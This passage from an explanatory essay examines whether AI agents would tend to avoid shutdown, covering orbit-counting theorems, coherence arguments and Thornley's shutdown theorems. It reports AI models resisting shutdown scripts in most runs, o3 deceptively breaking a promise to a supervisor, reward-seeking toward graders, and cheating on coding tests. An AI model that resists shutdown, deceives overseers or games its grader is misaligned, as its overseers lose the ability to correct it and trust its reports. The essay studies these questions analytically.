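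Their shutdown state gives its reward only once, whereas other states can give theirs repeatedly. Let V be the number of times the agent can expect to visit a state s if it goes there and keeps returning, with later visits counting for less. If shutdown is optimal, then

r(shutdown) ≥ V × r(s).

When V is greater than 1 and rewards are not negative, shutdown must have a higher reward than s (unless both are 0). Swapping the two rewards then makes avoiding shutdown better. If there are n states with V greater than 1, there are n such swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit within the training-compatible set weakly favor avoiding shutdown.

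The discount rate γ determines how many states qualify. If the agent first reaches a state at step d and can stay there forever,

V = γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ).

V is greater than 1 for any such state within 22 steps when γ = 0.9, and within 459 steps when γ = 0.99. An agent that cares more about the distant future therefore has more ways to prefer staying on.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, including finite sets of states and actions, a high discount rate, and rewards that are never negative. The last one matters a great deal because if every state had a reward of −1, the agent would lose one point by shutting down and one point at every step by staying on. Rearranging the rewards among the states would leave this function unchanged, so its whole orbit would favor shutdown.

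The assumption that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set is harder to accept. (A uniform draw would also require a cap on rewards, because any positive multiple of a compatible reward function is also compatible.) A random draw would give unfamiliar states arbitrary rewards. But the CoinRun agent didn't behave arbitrarily when the coin moved. It kept running to the end of the level, as it had throughout training. The example shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but also suggests that training makes some compatible goals more likely than others.

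Their result also depends on goals being about states. Suppose instead that the agent learns a utility function over histories, and the new situation begins a separate run whose histories never occurred in training. The training data then don't constrain the utilities of those histories. If the utility function can be any function of observation histories, the usual imbalance in favor of keeping options open returns. If it can be any function of action-observation histories, and the environment is deterministic with the same number of actions on every branch, each first action again gets an equal share of the utility functions. So requiring a goal to fit the training data doesn't settle which of the two results applies.

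### Whether reward becomes a goal

In May 2023, Turner added a note to several of his essays about the theorems, including *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, and the essay that introduced the pixel example. He called the work "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

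His main reason was that the essays had treated reward functions as goals. In practice, the training algorithm usually uses reward to update a neural network, making actions like those in high-reward runs more likely. The resulting network might pursue reward, or it might just have habits that earned reward during training. Counting the reward functions that favor survival is therefore not the same as counting the goals that trained agents will have.

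This is a serious objection to reading the theorems as forecasts, but it doesn't affect the mathematics. The theorems can also still be applied to agents that already plan with a utility function of their own, a use Turner kept after his exchange with Ngo. Turner's note says that the 2022 paper treated reward more realistically. That paper acknowledges that it uses the term "reward function" loosely and that training on a reward doesn't guarantee an agent that tries to maximize it.

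Whether training ever produces agents that pursue reward is partly an empirical question. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this at several stages of one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs.

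A model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader and developers agree, so the researchers had to create a conflict. They fine-tuned copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For example, in one copy's documents, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how much the two copies' styles differed. The documents had to cover both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that users shared it.

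Across 14 coding evaluations, later stages of o3 favored the grader more than earlier stages did when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The model's behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on simple Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete its coding task without the tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

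| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before reading any of the documents. The large change came from documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

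This method resembles a test of retargetability, although Højmark and colleagues don't present it that way. The researchers swapped the grader's preference with the other party's, which is a permutation of two elements, and checked whether the model's choice changed. The late version usually broke its promise under one belief about the grader and usually kept it under the other. The early version usually kept its promise under both. Training had made it easier to redirect the model by changing its beliefs about the grader.

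The study therefore weakens the suggestion that reward is irrelevant to what trained models pursue. A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a user asking a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that steering a newer model, Claude Fable 5, away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training.

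But the study doesn't restore the original use of the theorems. It found a particular disposition to follow whatever the grader seems to reward, not a random draw from an orbit of reward functions. A model with this disposition may care about the grader's verdict on its whole transcript, which includes its own actions. This would be a utility function over AOHs, but a highly structured one, so we could infer little about it from the equal split for arbitrary functions. Whether such a model resisted shutdown would depend on how it expected the grader to score a run that ended early.

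The evidence also comes mostly from short programming tasks and from one training run of one family of models. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training method extensively to get reliable results, and they aren't sure the method will work on more capable models, which might recognize the beliefs as implanted. They did check it on models they or others had trained to have known tendencies. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the average shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original.

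Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because paying attention to the grader works in almost any training environment. The mathematical model in *Physics of RL* (2026) leads to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very unlikely at first, provided that training is diverse enough. Trying to find out what earns reward can work across different environments, including those where a habit learned elsewhere may fail.

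### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Even if trained agents tend to avoid shutdown, Thorstad argues that this falls far short of what arguments for catastrophic risk require. Those arguments depend on a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Agents can pursue the same things to a lesser degree, just as most people pursue some money or power but very few want to rule the world.

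Thorstad points out that a tendency to resist shutdown would explain why people couldn't turn off an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the agent was trying to do so. Turner and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove it. Thorstad also cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

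This objection is correct about what the theorems prove, and moving from states to histories doesn't answer it. Almost all variants in the pixel example favor avoiding pixel 1, but the environment contains no people or resources. One could build a model in which an agent has to overpower people to stay on. The theorems might apply to that model, but only if its option sets had the right symmetry, and someone would still have to show that it resembled a real situation.

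Thorstad's other main objection is to predicting behavior by counting variants. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more variants that favor a crime without making him much more likely to commit one.

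He notes that the 2021 model doesn't represent how an agent learns its values. Krakovna and Kramar's model does, in a simple way, so their result partly answers this objection. But they assume that every goal compatible with training is equally likely, and Thorstad's example is meant to cast doubt on that kind of assumption. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier working paper by Thorstad, lists their theorem and the 2022 one among those it addresses.

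Thorstad expects capable agents to do better than a random draw because they can learn about morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that a language model is unlikely to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm.

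The o3 results show why an answer like this is weak evidence about behavior. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an example, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out anyway. However, the model had received no safety training, and breaking a promise about a file-editing tool is very far from trying to disempower humanity.

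## What the counts say about coherent preferences

Another common argument that AI systems would resist shutdown starts from coherent preferences instead of training. An agent with conflicting preferences may pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it began, and a very capable agent should notice this and stop. Its preferences would then be coherent, so it would act as if it maximized expected utility, and many people expect such an agent to protect itself. The counts are relevant to this last step, because whether the agent would protect itself depends on what its preferences are about.

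### Any behavior maximizes something

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries match the expected values of some utility function if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
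- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one it prefers.

The theorem doesn't state that any other agent will sometimes choose a plan that is worse by its own standards, as *There are no coherence theorems* points out, although people often cite it as proof of this. Its outcomes can also be anything, including final states, observation histories (OHs) and action-observation histories (AOHs).

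Shah used this freedom in 2018 to show that any policy maximizes some utility function. After each history h, the function gives the agent's next action a score of

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

For any policy, a utility function over whole histories can give the agent one point for each step at which it does what the policy prescribes. Over T steps, an agent that always follows the policy scores T, and an agent that departs from it at any step scores less. The policy can be to twitch forever or to always pick the option labeled "A". Coherence therefore rules out no behavior if the agent's preferences can be about whole histories that include its actions.

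The construction needs a small correction when runs can end early. Suppose a policy tells an agent to switch off at the first step, but to press left at every later step if it is still on. If a run lasts ten steps unless the agent switches off, following the policy scores 1, while staying on and then pressing left scores 9. To fix this, the function can give 0 for the rest of the run after any departure from the policy.

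Shah argued that coherence alone doesn't imply that an agent pursues goals. He still thinks people will probably build agents that do, and he wasn't arguing that AI is safe. A critic replied that reinforcement learning would remove a preference for running in circles, because training usually scores agents on later results. That may be true, but then the missing premise, that the agent cares about results, comes from a fact about training rather than from coherence.

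### Orbits of preferences

Turner connected this debate to the orbit counts in 2021. A permutation φ of the outcomes can relabel a preference ordering as well as a utility function. Under the relabeled ordering, the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y exactly when the original ordering prefers φ⁻¹(X) to φ⁻¹(Y), where φ⁻¹ undoes the relabeling. If u represents the original ordering, the agent with the relabeled one values X at

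Σ X(φ(o)) u(o) = Σ X(o) u(φ⁻¹(o)),

where both sums run over all outcomes o, and X(o) is the probability of o. The right side is the expected value of X under φ·u, so permuting the preferences permutes the utility function in the same way.

In the Pac-Man example, suppose an agent prefers death to the cherry and the cherry to the apple, and considers the cherry as good as a coin flip between death and the apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 represent these preferences, and so do 3, 2 and 1. Either way, relabeling the outcomes gives six orderings, and death comes first in two of them.

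Different variants of a utility function represent different preferences. Two variants that represented the same preferences could differ only in scale or zero point, but that would change the highest or lowest utility, and permutations change neither. The orbit of a preference ordering therefore has as many members as the orbit of its utility function, and the same share of each favors any given choice.

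All the earlier shares therefore apply to coherent preferences. Turner concluded that when his theorems apply, coherence over states or observation histories is evidence that an agent will tend to stay alive and keep its options open. Coherence over action-observation histories gives no basis for predicting an agent's behavior, because arbitrary utility functions over those histories produce no such tendency.

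### From a share to evidence

An observation is evidence for a prediction only if it makes the prediction more likely. We therefore need to know how likely each coherent preference ordering is and what the agent would do if it weren't coherent, but we can't get either from the orbit counts.

Suppose that the agent with ten buttons, one of them fatal, is equally likely to have every variant if it is coherent, and presses buttons at random if it is not. The random agent survives all 50 steps 0.5% of the time. An agent with coherent preferences over action-observation histories (AOHs) survives equally often, while one with coherent preferences over observation histories (OHs) survives 88.9% of the time.

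Coherence over OHs therefore makes survival about 172 times as likely. If we started with a 1% chance that the agent had such preferences and a 99% chance that it was pressing at random, seeing it survive would raise the 1% to about 64%. Coherence over AOHs doesn't change the prediction.

A huge ratio of variants can still be weak evidence. In the pixel example, almost every variant over OHs avoids pixel 1 at the first step, but an agent that picks its first pixel at random also avoids it 9,999 times out of 10,000. So learning that an agent is coherent barely changes what we expect it to do. Seeing it choose pixel 1 would be far more informative, because a random agent is about 10¹⁹⁶ times as likely to do that as a coherent one.

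Turner's negative conclusion about AOHs also depends on the prior, since functions over AOHs that ignore actions still favor survival.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects to Shah's argument on similar grounds. Coherence can matter by making some behavior more likely, even if it excludes none. Grace adds that an agent can look coherent from the outside while its actual preferences conflict.

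Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the one it had for $5. An observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it just wants a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs one against the other.

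Grace expects such changes to leave an agent close to its original preferences. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls might settle on twelve. It is unlikely to acquire a desire for one exact sequence of trades, or for twitching. This is a reason to doubt that all variants are equally likely, though Grace offers it as a guess and doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. The orbit counts can't measure this pressure, since they include only preferences that are already coherent.

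### Whether the domain is an extra assumption

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski saw Turner's result as a possible way to make "goal-directed" precise. People had argued for years about whether advanced AI would be goal-directed without agreeing on a definition. Turner had found one class of coherent preferences that mostly produces the behavior people expect of agents, and another that produces behavior that looks random. Demski suggested that this difference could serve as the distinction between having goals and lacking them.

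The proposal works better for classes of preferences than for individual agents. An agent that wants the screen to show R has a goal in the ordinary sense, but its utility function belongs to both classes, because a function over action-observation histories can ignore the actions. The classification also depends on the environment. If the agent can see a record of every button it presses, the contrast between the classes disappears.

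Turner suspected that goal-directedness comes more naturally from coherence over resources. He quoted John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, who observed that in a strategy game, the distant future depends mainly on a few resource counts. Agents that want to control anything in the distant future will therefore compete for the same few resources. This explanation depends on how the world is built, which whoever describes the environment must specify before the orbits are counted.

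Shah and Turner disagreed about how to describe the result. Shah held that coherence arguments need an additional assumption, such as the existence of a resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Turner replied that coherence arguments are sometimes enough, depending on what the agent is coherent over. He said that any coherence argument already specifies this domain, so he wasn't adding an assumption.

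Shah answered that the choice of domain is itself the assumption. He wanted an argument that people might really build a dangerous agent, and such an argument has to explain why the agent would have coherent preferences over states. He thought the disagreement was mostly about the word "assumption".

Shah's description is more useful for predicting how real systems behave. In the two-step screen example, either two thirds or one half of the variants favor staying on, depending on the domain, and coherence doesn't determine which domain to use.

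### Preferences about a shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents with preferences over trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. The theorems suggest that useful agents will often try to influence their own shutdown button. This differs from the even split one might expect given that trajectories are essentially action-observation histories (AOHs) when the agent sees the state.

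In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. These actions change only the probability of a press, which is lowest after "prevent" and highest after "cause". The theorem assumes six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account.
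- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X in a lottery between the two.
- Moving probability between lotteries it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- It is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it did when it could influence the button.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Suppose staying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the probability of a press is 10% after "prevent", 50% after "leave" and 90% after "cause". The three actions are then worth 9.4, 7 and 4.6.

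The last condition requires the agent to assign the same utility to shutting down whether it left the button alone or tried to prevent a press. Utility functions over AOHs can assign different utilities to these two cases, which is why they split evenly. Under the condition, swapping "prevent" with "leave" in every trajectory doesn't change the utility function, so the swap can't turn an agent that prevents a press into one that leaves the button alone.

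We can measure how much this matters by drawing utilities independently from one normal distribution and keeping the probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The first two rows of the table assume one possible trajectory after each combination of action and result.

| Utility function | Leave | Prevent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can value the three actions differently | 31.2% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Ignores the action at the button | 0% | 50% | 50% |
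| Ignores it, with ten possible futures if the agent stays on | 0% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

In the first row, all three actions are about equally likely. "Leave" is slightly less likely because it leaves more to chance. In the second row, no agent leaves the button alone, but half of them want to shut down. Agents strongly tend to resist shutdown only in the third row, where they can choose the best of ten futures if they stay on. In Thornley's model, a trajectory ends at shutdown, so a switched-off agent has no idle button presses that would give it a comparable set of futures.

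The condition covers only actions that affect the button. An agent that meets it can still care about all its other actions, whereas a utility function over OHs ignores every action.

Thornley's second theorem concerns how often an agent will care whether someone presses the button. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and don't depend on which other options are available. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefer more facts in runs of the same length. It can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run.

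The third theorem shows that patient agents will give something up now to get an outcome they prefer later. Take an agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. If finding no facts before shutdown is no better than shutting down at once, the agent will also give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. This theorem has its own restriction on what the agent can value, which is that trajectories with the same achievements at every step and the same time of shutdown must be equally good, however the agent brought them about.

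Thornley doubts that we could rely on the obvious remedy, which is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. An agent might learn not to block the button but still mislead people, make threats or build a decoy. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

### Being asked to shut down

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts five of the six conditions for the sake of argument and challenges the other, indifference to what the agent does at the button. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a person can ask it to.

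The request can change what the agent believes. In the example above, suppose it convinces the agent that staying on has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −100. Staying on is then worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1,

which is less than the 4 for shutting down. The agent now wants someone to press the button, even though it still meets all six of Thornley's conditions.

The request also becomes part of the trajectory. An agent that cares about people's wishes may distinguish between complying with a request and resisting it, even if it would be indifferent between the same actions without a request. It then violates the indifference condition. Thorstad argues that anyone who uses the theorem to predict a catastrophe must explain why agents would care so little about human wishes, and that the difficulty of perfect alignment doesn't show that they would.

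This is a good objection to applying the theorem directly to existential risk. But the change in beliefs helps only if the agent considers the catastrophe bad, and an agent that values only facts might not. Caring about requests helps only if that concern is strong and general enough, which Thornley doubts. Among arbitrary utility functions over histories, those that reward defying a request are as common as those that reward obeying it, so the counts don't favor either.

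Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, along with xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them in the prompt to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The results support Thorstad's distinction for most of these models, though none of the tasks involved serious harm.

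Another way out is to give up completeness. Thornley and others have explored agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, but it isn't indifferent between them either, so no single utility function describes it and the orbit counts don't apply. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid games to choose at random between run lengths and to collect coins efficiently within each. Thorstad objects that such an agent will extend its run only half the time, even when extending it would be harmless and earn far more coins.

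### Caring about the future and caring about other things

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead separates preferences about the state of the world after a plan is finished from all other preferences, including those about what happens along the way. For example, a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another is wasting money if they care only about the final pizza, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

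Byrnes proposes an AI that scores each plan on how many paperclips there will eventually be and on whether "the humans will remain in control". The second score can't depend only on the final state, because an AI could take control from people and return it later. He admits he doesn't know how to make an AI reliably learn the concept of humans remaining in control. A critic asked him to state the proposal mathematically and test it in a simple environment.

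In comments on the essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Byrnes suggests asking whether an agent cares about what will happen in the future, instead of whether it resembles an expected utility maximizer. If it does care, he expects it to pursue the usual instrumental goals unless its other concerns override them. Byrnes hasn't found a good argument for some people's view that concern for the distant future would eventually crowd out everything else as an agent became more reflective, though he accepts that agents who care only about the distant future will tend to have more influence over it.

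Byrnes's distinction doesn't match the one between observation histories and action-observation histories. Arbitrary utility over observation histories can value every moment along the way, yet in the pixel example it favors survival even more strongly than utility over final images does. A commenter made a similar point to Byrnes, citing Turner's results. Caring about the process weakens the tendency to survive only if the agent can care about differences that it still controls after shutdown.

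Human control is also hard to capture with utility over histories, because it depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently. Suppose two agents produce the same history, in which nobody asks for a shutdown, but only one of them would have obeyed such a request. Any utility function over histories must give both runs the same value. A commenter on Turner's work suggested defining utility over policies instead, since a policy includes what the agent would have done if asked.

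But if utility can be any function of the policy, goals again split evenly among the possible first actions. A policy specifies an action for every situation, including those that never arise, so equally many policies begin with each first action. This is true even if the environment involves chance or shutdown ends the run. A utility function over policies can reward leaving people in control, but most such functions have nothing to do with control.
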